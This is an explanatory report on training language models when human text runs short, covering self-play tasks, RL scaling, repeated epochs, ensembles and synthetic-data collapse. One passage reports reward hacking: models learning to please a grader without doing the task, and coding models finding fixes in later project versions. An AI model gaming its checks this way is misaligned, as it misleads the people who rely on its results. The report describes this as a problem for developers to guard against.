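AlphaProof still needed problems to work on, but *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) had a single model write its own. The model proposes a short program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program to find the output. The model then has to work out the output from the program and input, an input from the program and output, or the program from example inputs and outputs. The interpreter also checks the model's answer.

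The model also earns a reward for proposing useful tasks. If it solves a task in a fraction s of its attempts, the reward for proposing that task is 1 − s, or zero if it always succeeds or always fails. Tasks it solves only occasionally therefore earn the highest reward, and these tasks get harder as the model improves.

In *Absolute Zero*, a coding model with 7 billion parameters trained on tasks it made itself, and its average score on coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best earlier model of that size in the comparison scored 48.6 after training on 57,000 selected problems. But that model started from a general base model, and *Absolute Zero* reached only about 46.8 from the same base. Self-made tasks therefore came close to human-selected ones without clearly beating them. Gains grew with the size of the coding model, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2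 at 14 billion.

### How far this training scales

Reinforcement learning began as a small addition to pretraining. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 3.75 percent as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Later models have used far more. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* describes scaling up a coding model's reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same base model, until training after pretraining used more computation than pretraining did. The model was still improving on the company's own coding tests.

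There is a limit for any one model and set of tasks. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time on experiments and found that success rates followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is its ceiling, C is the computation used, M is the computation needed for half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, ten times M achieves 91 percent of the possible gain and a hundred times M achieves 99 percent, so more computation soon adds little. But developers can raise the ceiling. More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, and a larger model also had a higher ceiling.

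*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) found steadier growth in two video games. The researchers rated their game-playing programs on the Elo scale used in chess, and each tenfold increase in computation added 224 points in one game and 241 in the other. On the standard scale, a program with that lead outscores the weaker one about four times in five. The trend held for up to a hundred times the computation used in their small experiments. The programs were not language models, and the researchers doubt that every environment has such a law.

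Released models also suggest that large gains are possible without new pretraining. The analyst firm SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, GPT-4o scored 128.8 in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025. If the report is right, OpenAI gained about 21 points in 15 months by improving what came after pretraining. The best models without reasoning training gained about 6 points a year.

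The philosopher Toby Ord is more sceptical about how well reinforcement learning scales. Epoch AI replied that the data is limited and that developers have probably made the training much more efficient since o1 and o3.

### Whether it still depends on human text

Reinforcement learning for language models nearly always starts from a model pretrained on human text. A model with random parameters and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10^50 attempts, so it would never receive its first reward. If reinforcement learning only brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining, a shortage of text would eventually limit reinforcement learning too.

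Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess to test how pretraining affects later reinforcement learning. They pretrained models on human games and then trained them with reinforcement learning on puzzles with one correct solution. The models that best predicted human games after pretraining solved the most puzzles after reinforcement learning, and those pretrained on more games improved faster. A model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, also found that a lower pretraining loss led to better results from reinforcement learning on coding.

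Good pretraining data still matters, but pretraining may take up a smaller share of computation as models are trained with more of it. In the chess experiments, the best share to use for reinforcement learning grew with total computation, from 5 to 32 percent for a model with 20 million parameters.

Shen and colleagues also found that on easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves the model was already likely to choose. On hard puzzles, it could bring out correct moves the model had almost never chosen before, although it also reinforced some wrong ones. Larger models became much more likely to solve a puzzle on one attempt, but hardly more likely to solve it at least once in sixteen attempts, so much of the gain was in reliability. Still, the results on hard puzzles are evidence against the claim that this training can only strengthen what a model already tends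 to do.

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, trained two models from random parameters without any human text. One model writes small computer programs, and the other learns to predict their output. The first earns a reward when the second learns something from the programs that builds on the second's recent progress. Rewarding difficulty alone would not work, because random output is hard to predict but contains nothing to learn.

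With more computation, the second model got steadily better at predicting English text, images, music and speech, none of which it had trained on. It also learned to infer simple rules, such as reversing a string, from examples in its context. But the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, and a hand-designed source of artificial grammar worked better for text and code. The team also used some real text and DNA to choose training settings, though not to train the models.

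To explain the result, Cowsik and colleagues split the data penalty in the scaling law into two parts. With the letters changed to avoid confusion, their formula is

L = E + A/N^a + B/K^b + G/U^g

K is the amount of information about the particular world that produced the text, such as names, dates and laws. U is the amount of general structure that many kinds of data share, such as repetition and nesting. A model can generate more U, but K has to come from outside. If the formula is right, the loss can't fall below E + B/K^b without new information about the world, however much general structure the model generates.

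Models no longer seem to need human text for everything they learn, at least at small scale. But human text is still the main source of facts about people and places, and nobody has yet shown that a large, useful model can start training without it.

### Tasks as a new kind of data

A task needs a question, a way to check the answer and often an environment for the model to work in, such as a copy of a code repository or an imitation of a shopping website. Someone has to build all this, so critics can reasonably say that a shortage of tasks has only replaced the shortage of text.

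Barber and Denain found that most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost $300,000. They cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. At $200 to $2,000 each, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks.

These prices are manageable because a model can learn from each task many times. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that training uses about $2,400 of computation per task, which is more than most tasks cost to make. The supply of tasks therefore depends mainly on money and skilled labour. Barber and Denain's interviewees said the hardest part is keeping quality high while building more tasks.

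Models have begun to do some of this work. Cursor uses earlier versions of its Composer model to set up coding environments and check that they run. It also trained Composer 2.5 partly on synthetic tasks. *Absolute Zero* showed in 2025 that a model could invent simple coding tasks, and Cursor's work also automates the setup of realistic software projects. This weakens the objection that people must build everything, but automation also creates new problems. Cursor had to use monitoring agents to diagnose problems in training Composer 2.5, and concluded that reinforcement learning at large scale needs increasing care.

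### Tasks without an automatic check

Automatic checks work well for arithmetic but badly for many things people pay for, such as legal advice, teaching and good prose. Even in programming, tests show whether code works but not whether it will be easy to maintain. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the same tests even though some are much better designed.

Developers can now check a wider range of tasks. Barber and Denain describe rapid growth in office tasks, such as building a spreadsheet table or updating customer records, where software can compare the result with a correct version. For less exact work, another language model can grade the answer against a written list of criteria, but the model being trained may learn to get high grades without doing the task well.

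Models can cheat even when a check looks exact. In some coding tasks, they found the answer by looking up later versions of the project, where programmers had already fixed the bug. Interviewees said that resistance to such cheating was the most important quality of a task. Making a grader robust usually takes many rounds of revision.

Skills learned on checkable tasks may also carry over to other work. In *Absolute Zero*, training only on coding tasks that the models made themselves raised average mathematics scores by 10.9 points for the general 7-billion-parameter model and 15.2 for the coding one. But mathematics also has exact answers, so this is weak evidence that such skills carry over to essays or legal advice. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought that mathematics tasks transferred less well to other abilities.

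Silver and Sutton's grounded rewards would not require a known correct answer, and Cursor already uses people's interactions with Composer to train it further. Training on such feedback works best when results come quickly and in large numbers. A programmer may reject a bad suggestion within seconds, while a patient may not know for years whether a treatment has worked.

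## How far the same text can be reused

A developer who runs short of new text can train on the old text again. Training on a dataset four times is nearly as good as training once on four times as much text. After that, each repetition adds less, and too many make the model worse. Since 2025, researchers have found ways to delay that point by using far more computation on the same text. In small experiments, the best methods match what ordinary training achieves with 5 to 13 times as much text. But the datasets in these experiments were thousands of times smaller than those used to train leading models, and some of the gains may not carry over to that scale.

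### The four-epoch rule

Most work on repetition starts from a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues, who trained models with up to 9 billion parameters on up to 900 billion tokens. For a fixed amount of computation, training for up to four epochs, or passes through the same text, gave almost the same loss as using only new text. According to *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), which extends this work to mixtures of scarce and plentiful text, Muennighoff and colleagues found worthwhile gains up to about 16 epochs and no further gains after about 40.

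Muennighoff and colleagues described the decline with a formula for the effective amount of data, D′, which takes the place of D in the scaling law:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first epoch, and R* is a constant of about 15 that sets how slowly repeats lose their value. Over four epochs, R is 3, so D′ is U + 15U × (1 − e^(−0.2)), or about 3.7U.

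| Epochs | Value of all epochs together | Value of the last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 × U | 1.00 × U |
| 2 | 2.0 × U | 0.97 × U |
| 4 | 3.7 × U | 0.85 × U |
| 8 | 6.6 × U | 0.65 × U |
| 16 | 10.5 × U | 0.38 × U |
| 40 | 14.9 × U | 0.08 × U |
| Unlimited | 16 × U | 0 |

In the scaling law with the corrected constants, training once on 1.4 trillion tokens leaves a data penalty of 0.075. Training on the same tokens for four epochs reduces it to 0.046, almost as low as the 0.045 for 5.6 trillion tokens of new text. Unlimited epochs would reduce it only to 0.027.

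Epoch AI's estimate of the stock already allows for repetition, so only gains beyond that would postpone its dates.

### When repetition does harm

According to the formula, an extra epoch can be useless but never harmful. In practice, a model trained on the same pages too many times begins to overfit, meaning that it memorises them and gets worse at predicting other text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) note in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that, before fitting the formula, Muennighoff and colleagues removed most of the runs that overfitted.

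Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, put the harm into the scaling law. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion distinct tokens, for up to 16 epochs. The simplest version of their law is

L = E + A/N^a + B/(U(1 + R))^b + P × R × N/U

In the third term, every repeated token counts as new. The last term is the penalty for overfitting, which rises with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per distinct token. P is a constant that depends on how the developer trains the model. Even this version fits Muennighoff's own data much better than the original formula. A fuller version with four constants fits better still, and in it the penalty grows faster than the number of repeats.

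The simple version gives a best number of epochs for any model and dataset. Loss is lowest where the benefit of a little more repetition equals its cost, which is where

(1 + R)^(1+b) = bB × U^(1−b) / (P × N)

If b is 0.366, as in the corrected scaling law, a model ten times larger should train for about a fifth as many epochs on the same text.

The full law also changes how a developer should spend a fixed amount of computation. With 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations, a developer following the Chinchilla law would train a model with 700 million parameters for ten epochs. Muennighoff's law gives 950 million parameters and seven epochs, and the full law gives 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs. Lovelace and colleagues trained all three models and measured perplexities of 20.4, 19.3 and 17.7. Past a certain budget, a larger model is therefore a better use of computation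 than more epochs, although it costs more to run for users.

### Stronger regularisation and combined models

Regularisation techniques discourage a model from memorising its training text. The most common one in language models is weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. Parameters stay away from zero only if the patterns they encode keep recurring in the text, so the model loses one-off details. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70 percent. By the equation above, this multiplies the best number of epochs by about 2.4.

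Kim and colleagues asked how a developer with unlimited computation but only 200 million tokens of web text should train a model. With standard settings, a model with 300 million parameters overfitted after too many epochs, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then tuned weight decay, learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) and the number of epochs together for each model size. The largest models needed a weight decay of 3.2, about 30 times the usual value. With these settings, loss fell steadily as models grew.

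Kim and colleagues got a further gain from ensembles, in which several models are trained separately on the same text and their predictions are averaged. Averaging helps because the models make different mistakes. Suppose one model gives the correct token a probability of 0.4 in one sentence and 0.1 in another, and a second model does the reverse. Each model has an average loss of 1.61. Averaging their probabilities gives 0.25 in both sentences, for a loss of 1.39. Kim and colleagues average on a logarithmic scale, which has a similar effect. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

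To express these gains as text, Kim and colleagues calculated how much data the standard recipe would need to reach the same loss.

| Method with 200 million tokens | Lowest loss | Equivalent amount of text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe, best model size and epochs | 3.75 | 1 × |
| Tuned weight decay, one model of unlimited size | 3.43 | 2.29 × |
| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 3.17 | 5.17 × |

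The last two rows are extrapolations, since nobody can train an unlimited model. The best ensemble actually trained had five models with 1.4 billion parameters each and was equivalent to having 3.75 times as much text.

An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much computation to answer a question. Distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another, avoids most of this extra computation. Kim and colleagues generated text with an ensemble of eight, then trained a single new model with 300 million parameters on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best ordinary model of its size, so it kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement over that model.

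### The 17.5-fold saving

The largest saving in data in the study came from continued pretraining. Kim and colleagues further trained Llama 3.2, a finished model with 3 billion parameters, on 4 billion tokens from a 73-billion-token collection of mathematical text. They compared the result with a model trained on the whole collection.

| Further training | Average score on three mathematics tests |
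|---|---|
| None | 24.3 |
| 4 billion tokens, default settings | 30.6 |
| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches | 34.5 |
| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches, several epochs | 35.8 |
| Eight models trained as in the previous row, combined | 40.6 |
| 73 billion tokens, default settings | 39.2 |

The ensemble beat the model trained on all 73 billion tokens, which Kim and colleagues count as a 17.5-fold reduction in the data needed. That figure probably overstates what reuse achieved. Nearly 4 of the ensemble's 10 points over the default came from smaller batches, which are unrelated to repetition. The 73-billion-token model kept the default settings and might also have improved with smaller batches. A single model trained on the 4 billion tokens did not match the 73-billion-token model. Weight decay, which was very important in the main experiments, did not help here.

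Even so, the result applies directly to a problem developers already have. Good mathematical text, specialised code and writing in smaller languages often come to only a few billion tokens, so the experiment was close to the scale of the real problem.

### The slowrun benchmark

In February 2026, the research group Q Labs opened a public contest on this question, called *NanoGPT Slowrun*. Every entrant trains on the same 100 million tokens of web text, and the lowest loss on unseen text wins. The name refers to "speedruns", contests to train a small model as fast as possible. The main track has almost no limit on computation, but other tracks limit training to 15 minutes, one hour or two hours on eight Nvidia H100 processors.

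The opening entry had a loss of 3.402 and took 47 minutes on eight processors, which cost about $12. By late April, the unlimited record was 3.001, from an ensemble that took 68 hours on 32 processors. The ensemble used about 350 times as much processor time and reduced perplexity by a third.

Over the same two months, the one-hour record fell from 3.402 to 3.195, about half as far, with hardly any more computation. The entrants changed the model's design, reshuffled documents between epochs and averaged the model's parameters over the later part of training. Much of the early progress therefore came from better methods, which are easy for a developer to adopt. Some, such as a better activation function, might help just as much with plentiful data, so the gains may not all come from reuse.

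In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) build an ensemble with less computation by saving many versions of one model during a single long run, rather than training each member from scratch. Every two epochs, the training program raises the learning rate to push the model away from its current solution, lowers it so that the model settles on a new one, and saves the result. Each version is also trained to imitate the one before it. At the end, the researchers use a small set of unseen text to decide how much weight to give each version. The best combination included versions that were poor on their own but got different tokens right from the others.

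With a model of 1.8 billion parameters, *q0* needed 56 epochs in total to match eight separate models trained for 32 epochs each, or 256 in total. Its loss was 3.003 at 256 epochs and 2.987 at 960, a reduction of only 0.016 for nearly four times as much computation.

Mandal and colleagues estimate that Nanochat, a simple public training recipe, would need 12.9 times as much data to match the 960-epoch result. Kim's 5.17 is relative to a recipe with a tuned model size and number of epochs, so the two figures do not show that *q0* more than doubled Kim's gain. *q0* also takes more computation to use, because every saved version in the ensemble has to process each question. A developer could distil the ensemble into one model, but Mandal and colleagues did not try this.

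It makes sense to repeat the text until repetition stops helping, and only then to train more models for an ensemble. With a budget of four epochs, one model trained for all four had a loss of 3.365, while an ensemble of four models trained for one epoch each had a loss of 3.687.

### Training time as the limit

Batch size, the amount of text a model processes between adjustments to its parameters, also affects how often text can be reused. Developers usually choose large batches so that many processors can share the work. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) found that smaller batches were better for repeated text, in tests on models with 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters, trained mostly on 1 billion distinct tokens. Small batches make each adjustment noisier, and the noise seems to hinder memorising.

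For the largest model, reducing the batch from 512 sequences of text to 64 lowered the loss from 3.124 to 2.977 and raised the best number of epochs from 8 to 20. Min then cut the documents into new sequences for every epoch and changed how the model stores its vocabulary, which lowered the loss to 2.946 at 32 epochs. The smallest model kept improving for 240 epochs. The choice of weight decay mattered less with small batches, so the gains from the two techniques partly overlap and will not simply multiply.

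Small batches make training slow. The model has to finish one batch before it starts the next, so extra processors help only up to a point. Min extrapolated to a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion distinct tokens, and found that getting within 0.001 of the lowest possible loss would take about 214 epochs and 340 million consecutive adjustments. At 2.1 seconds per adjustment, training would take 22.6 years on about 6,100 H100 processors. Spreading the model over eight times as many processors would make training an estimated 3.75 times faster, but it would still take about six years.

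Min calls these numbers illustrative because they extrapolate far beyond the measurements. As a rough check, scaling up Min's measured epoch counts with the equation for the best number of epochs in the simple law from Lovelace and colleagues gives roughly 140 to 195 epochs, depending on which of Min's models is the starting point. The estimate of 214 is therefore not unreasonable.

The total computation would be about 9 × 10^26 operations, which is not far out of reach for the largest developers, but they would run out of time first. A developer with a deadline would have to use larger batches or stop sooner, and accept a higher loss. Even with a deadline, more processors are not always better. In one of Min's comparisons, small batches on 16 processors beat large batches on 64 within the same moderately long deadline.

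### Synthetic patterns before text

Spare computation can also be used for pre-pretraining, in which a model trains on artificial patterns before it trains on text. The patterns might be nested brackets that have to close in the right order, or grids of cells that change according to a hidden rule. A program can generate any amount of them, and researchers hope they teach the model to track structure.

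Stern and colleagues compared pre-pretraining on artificial patterns with repeating real text. They fixed the computation at 10^18 operations and the text at 100 million tokens, and moved up to 10 percent of the computation to pre-pretraining. With each of the three kinds of pattern they tried, the model was worse at predicting text than when the same computation was used for extra epochs on real text.

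The comparison is weaker evidence against pre-pretraining than it seems, because 10^18 operations are enough for only about three epochs at the model sizes tested, and text repeated for up to four epochs is nearly as good as new text. A fairer test for a developer who has run out of text would begin after dozens of epochs.

Pre-pretraining on two kinds of pattern helped models trained on 50 or 100 million tokens of text when its computation was added to the computation for text instead of replacing part of it. With 1 billion tokens, the advantage disappeared. An earlier reported gain also depended on the random values from which training starts. Stern and colleagues reproduced that gain, a 5.4 percent improvement in perplexity, then changed the scale of some of the starting values. This improved the ordinary model by 9 percent, and pre-pretraining no longer made any difference.

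Models also forgot the patterns as soon as training on text began. Mixing a few patterns into every batch prevented the forgetting but did not significantly improve predictions of text.

### Diffusion language models

Nearly all large language models predict text from left to right, so in every epoch they learn to predict the same next word from the same preceding words. A diffusion language model instead learns to fill in randomly hidden words. The hidden words change with each epoch, so the same page provides many different prediction tasks.

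In 2025, this led to a debate about whether the standard autoregressive design, which works from left to right, wastes scarce text. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) used Muennighoff's formula to compare this design with diffusion, and concluded that diffusion does better when data is limited. Ni and colleagues made a similar case in a blog post that year, calling diffusion models "super data learners".

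Kim and colleagues objected that none of the recent papers on data efficiency, including these two, had tuned regularisation, and that most had not trained for the best number of epochs. A left-to-right model with ordinary weight decay overfits early, which makes any design that overfits later look better by comparison. The case for diffusion has since weakened, because Min got a small left-to-right model to benefit from 240 epochs. Cutting documents into new sequences for each epoch also gives a left-to-right model some of the variety that diffusion gets from hiding different words.

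No diffusion model appears in the slowrun records up to early May 2026, although the contest is about this problem. This is only weak evidence against diffusion models, because researchers can usually calculate only an upper bound on a diffusion model's loss, which puts it at a disadvantage in a contest decided by loss. Diffusion models probably tolerate more repetition than left-to-right models with standard settings, but whether they still have an advantage over well-tuned ones is an open question.

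### From small experiments to leading models

The four-epoch rule has the best support at large scale. Muennighoff's largest runs used 900 billion tokens, a fiftieth of the 45 trillion that DeepSeek used for V4.1-Flash. The newer methods were tested on much smaller datasets. DeepSeek's 45 trillion tokens are 15,000 times Min's largest dataset, 28,000 times Kim's and 450,000 times the slowrun's.

Kim and colleagues have some evidence that their gains would hold with more data. They repeated the experiment with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens, and the fitted curves implied a roughly constant saving at every size. But the experiments span only an eightfold range, and the fits are noisy. The gains may not hold at larger scale, since in the pre-pretraining results an advantage that was clear at 100 million tokens had gone by 1 billion. Q Labs also says it is an open question how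 its winning methods behave at larger scale.

The experiments also used models that were very large relative to their data. The *q0* model has 18 parameters for every distinct token. At that ratio, a developer with 45 trillion distinct tokens would need a model with 810 trillion parameters, while V4.1-Flash has 552 billion. Current models have far fewer parameters per token, so overfitting should be a much smaller problem. Their developers could probably go well beyond four epochs without special precautions, but would also gain less from strong weight decay.

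Getting the full benefit would take an implausible amount of computation for large datasets. Kim's best ensemble took roughly 11,000 times as many operations as the compute-optimal rule would assign to 200 million tokens. Applying the same multiple to 100 trillion distinct tokens, about the middle of Epoch AI's range, gives 3 × 10^31 operations, more than 300,000 times as many as a training run of 10^26 operations. Developers could get only part of the gain on their main datasets, but nearly all of it on a few billion tokens of mathematics or a smaller language.

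Even the full gain would only delay the shortage. If demand for text grows 2.4-fold a year, a fivefold saving would delay it by less than two years, and a thirteenfold saving by about three. At the slower growth that developers have disclosed since 2024, a fivefold saving would delay it by about three years.

A large laboratory could test directly how much new text repetition can replace. It could train a model with 10 billion parameters on only 1 trillion tokens for 16 epochs, using the best known regularisation. That would take about 10^24 operations, a quarter of what V4.1-Flash needed. The laboratory would then train the same model on 2, 4 and 8 trillion tokens of new text, tuning the settings just as carefully, and see which of these results the repeated text matched. Repeating the test with 10 billion and 100 billion tokens, and with models scaled to match, would show whether the saving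 in new text shrinks as datasets grow. The comparison should include an ensemble distilled into a single model, since that is what a company would deploy, and should measure knowledge of rare facts as well as loss.

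## Whether machine-written text can replace human text

A developer can have a model rewrite a page, or write something new, instead of training on the same page again. Models trained only on the output of earlier models get steadily worse, but developers can largely avoid this by adding machine-written text to the human text rather than replacing it. In controlled experiments since 2025, small models learned more from a mixture of human and rewritten text than from human text alone. But rewriting can't add facts that are in neither the page nor the rewriting model. Developers also collect machine-written text unintentionally, because between a tenth and a third of English web pages now seem to contain it.

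### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

Model collapse can happen even without a language model. Suppose a program draws 100 numbers at random from a bell curve with a variance of 1, fits a new curve to them, and draws the next 100 numbers from that. It sets the new variance to the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. This is always a little smaller than their average squared distance from the true mean, so the estimate is 1 percent too low on average. The error compounds with each generation, and after 100 generations the expected variance is 0.99^100, or about 0.37.

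The table shows how this affects unusual values, assuming that the variance falls to 0.37 and the mean doesn't move.

| Distance from the mean | Share at the start | Share after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 | 32% | 9.8% |
| More than 2 | 4.6% | 0.09% |
| More than 3 | 0.27% | 0.00007% |

Values more than 1 from the mean are still about a third as common as before. The frequency of values more than 3 from the mean has fallen from one in 370 to one in 1.4 million.

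Statisticians usually correct the estimate by dividing by 99 instead of 100. The expected variance then stays at 1, but only because a few runs drift to very high values. In a typical run, the variance still falls to about 0.36 after 100 generations. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that even with the correction, the variance eventually shrinks to zero with probability one.

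Facts can disappear in a similar way. Suppose one page in a million mentions a certain village, and a model that reproduces this frequency perfectly writes a million pages to train the next generation of models. There is a 37 percent chance that none of those pages mentions the village. If that happens, later generations cannot recover the missing information.

Larger samples slow the process. With a million numbers per generation, the expected variance falls by only a millionth each time, so chance alone would hardly affect common patterns in a training set of trillions of tokens, though rare facts would still be at risk. Shumailov and colleagues also point to errors that larger samples don't remove, which arise when a model can't represent the true distribution or when its training method favours some patterns over others.

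### Nine generations of a small language model

Shumailov and colleagues tested language models using OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters. They trained the finished model further on wikitext2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity on that kind of text from 115 to 34. They then gave it blocks of 64 tokens and had it generate the next 64 after each block, until the artificial dataset was as large as the original. The next model trained on that dataset and generated another dataset. They continued for nine generations and ran the experiment five times.

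When each model was trained only on the previous model's output, perplexity on the human articles rose by 20 to 28 points. When the researchers included a random 10 percent of the original text in every round, performance got only slightly worse. Later models produced more text that was very likely under the first model, but also more that the first model would almost never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth model wrote a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

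This is good evidence that collapse can happen, but the set-up made it more likely than it would be in practice. The researchers generated text with beam search, which searches for the most probable continuation, so unusual wording was less likely to appear from the start. They also discarded most or all of the human text at each generation, which a developer has no reason to do.

### Adding to the human text instead of replacing it

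Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared training on machine-written text alone with training on both that text and the original data. They trained models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a 470-million-token set of simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the stories, so the "real" data was also synthetic. Each generation of models wrote a new set of the same size. When the new set replaced the old one, loss rose with each generation, and it rose faster if the models favoured their most likely words. When each model trained on the original stories and every later set, loss stayed level or fell.

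Models in the second group had more text, so the researchers also tried all-synthetic datasets that grew at the same rate. Models trained on those datasets still got worse, though more slowly, so the benefit of keeping the original data didn't come only from the extra volume.

To explain the results, Gerstgrasser and colleagues used linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Each generation produces new data from the previous fit and adds fresh noise. The first model, fitted to real data, has an expected error of

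c = σ²d / (T − d − 1)

where σ² is the variance of the noise, d is the number of input variables and T is the number of data points in each batch. If each batch replaces the last, every round adds its full share of noise and the error after n generations is c × n. If the batches accumulate, the error is

c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/n²)

which never exceeds c × π²/6, or about 1.64c. The batch added in generation i is only 1/i of the data at that point, so its noise shifts the fit by 1/i as much. Squaring that shift gives 1/i².

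The next table gives the error as a multiple of c. The last column, added here for comparison, is the approximate error if every batch were new human data.

| Generation | Replace | All synthetic, but growing | Accumulate | New human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

Keeping older text alongside model output prevents errors from growing without limit, so the decline that Baumann and colleagues build into their welfare model should be mild for developers who do this. But the synthetic data doesn't improve the model in this example. After 100 generations, the developer has a hundred times as much data and a slightly worse model than at the start, whereas the same amount of human data would have reduced the error by 99 percent. Unfiltered model output is therefore a poor substitute for new human text, even when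 it does little harm.

Accumulation was less effective for images. In a test with pictures of faces, the error still rose slowly, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mention an earlier study in which a different model, trained on a much smaller dataset, deteriorated quickly even with accumulation.

### How one percent can do harm

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 result by Dohmatob and colleagues that seems to contradict this, in which model collapse can occur when only 1 percent of the training data is synthetic. The two results are compatible because the two groups define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count only an error that grows without limit, while Dohmatob and colleagues also count an error that stops falling as the dataset grows.

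A simple calculation shows how a small share can have this effect. Suppose a researcher estimates an average from n measurements with a variance of 1. A share p of the measurements comes from a model whose average is wrong by b. The expected squared error is then about

1/n + (p × b)²

More data reduces the first term but not the second. If p is 1 percent and b is 1, the second term is 0.0001. With 100 measurements, the second term is a hundredth of the first and hardly matters. With 10,000, the terms are equal, and with a million, nearly all the error comes from the synthetic data.

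This limit depends on the synthetic share staying constant as the dataset grows, and on the synthetic data being wrong in a consistent direction. A developer can lower the limit by removing synthetic text or making it more accurate. There is also little direct evidence for language models. The theory covers simplified regression models, and the experiment that Kang and colleagues describe used a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and a collection of simple stories. Dohmatob and colleagues suggest that larger models may reduce the problem without eliminating it.

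### Rewriting, exercises and automatic checks

Developers who make synthetic data on purpose most often use rephrasing, in which a model rewrites an existing web page, rather than just feeding a model's raw output back into training. Kang and colleagues used one instruction to produce clear prose like Wikipedia's and another to produce questions and answers. A rambling forum post about a slipping bicycle chain could become a short article on worn gears, or a question with a clear answer. Because each text starts from a different page, the results keep much of the web's variety.

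Rephrasing can also make training text more like people's conversations with chatbots. In *BeyondWeb* (2025), the data company DatologyAI used GPT-4o to classify 10,000 web documents and found that less than 2.7 percent of the text was conversational.

A model can also write new material, such as textbooks and exercises. Kang and colleagues had a model with 7 billion parameters write textbooks from outlines based on web pages. The chapters were about 450 tokens long and often ended in exercises. Writing new material relies more on what the model already knows, so its mistakes and gaps are more likely to end up in the training data.

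If the exercises have exact answers, a program can check the solutions and discard the wrong ones, much as in reinforcement learning. Suppose a model writes 1,000 solutions, 300 of them correct, and the program accepts every correct solution and 5 percent of the wrong ones. It keeps 300 correct solutions and 35 wrong ones, so about 90 percent of the resulting data is correct, compared with 30 percent before checking.

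### Pretraining on mixtures

Kang and colleagues trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens and measured their loss on a varied set of human text. With larger amounts of data, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached a given loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Rephrased text alone was no better than web text, and textbooks alone were clearly worse.

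The best share of rephrased text was about 30 percent in most of the larger runs. The best share of textbooks was often below 5 percent in small runs and increased with scale. A mixture with one third textbooks began to do better than pure web text after about 20 billion tokens.

The web text in these experiments was unfiltered, so ordinary filtering might have provided some of the same benefit. Larger models also tolerated a high share of synthetic text less well than smaller ones. Kang and colleagues tested only one generation, so their results don't show what happens when models repeatedly train on each other's output.

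DatologyAI, which sells data curation, trained larger models on mixtures of 60 percent web text and 40 percent synthetic text. The table compares its own rephrased data with web text alone and with Nemotron-Synth, a set of rephrased web pages from Nvidia. The scores are average accuracy on 14 tests.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Web text only | With Nemotron-Synth | With BeyondWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
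| 1 billion | 1 trillion | 50.7 | 54.3 | 57.4 |
| 3 billion | 180 billion | 53.5 | 58.8 | 60.8 |
| 8 billion | 180 billion | 56.6 | 61.1 | 63.7 |

With BeyondWeb, the largest model needed only 23 billion tokens to match the web-only result. Some of the gain comes from choosing better pages, because DatologyAI rephrased pages from a carefully selected collection, while the web-only models trained on lightly filtered text.

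Another DatologyAI experiment is more relevant to a shortage of text. The company trained 1-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens each, but most of the models had only 10 billion tokens of good web text.

| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| 10 billion tokens of web text, used twice | 45.5 |
| 20 billion tokens of web text, used once | 46.2 |
| 10 billion tokens of web text, plus continuations written by a model | 46.2 |
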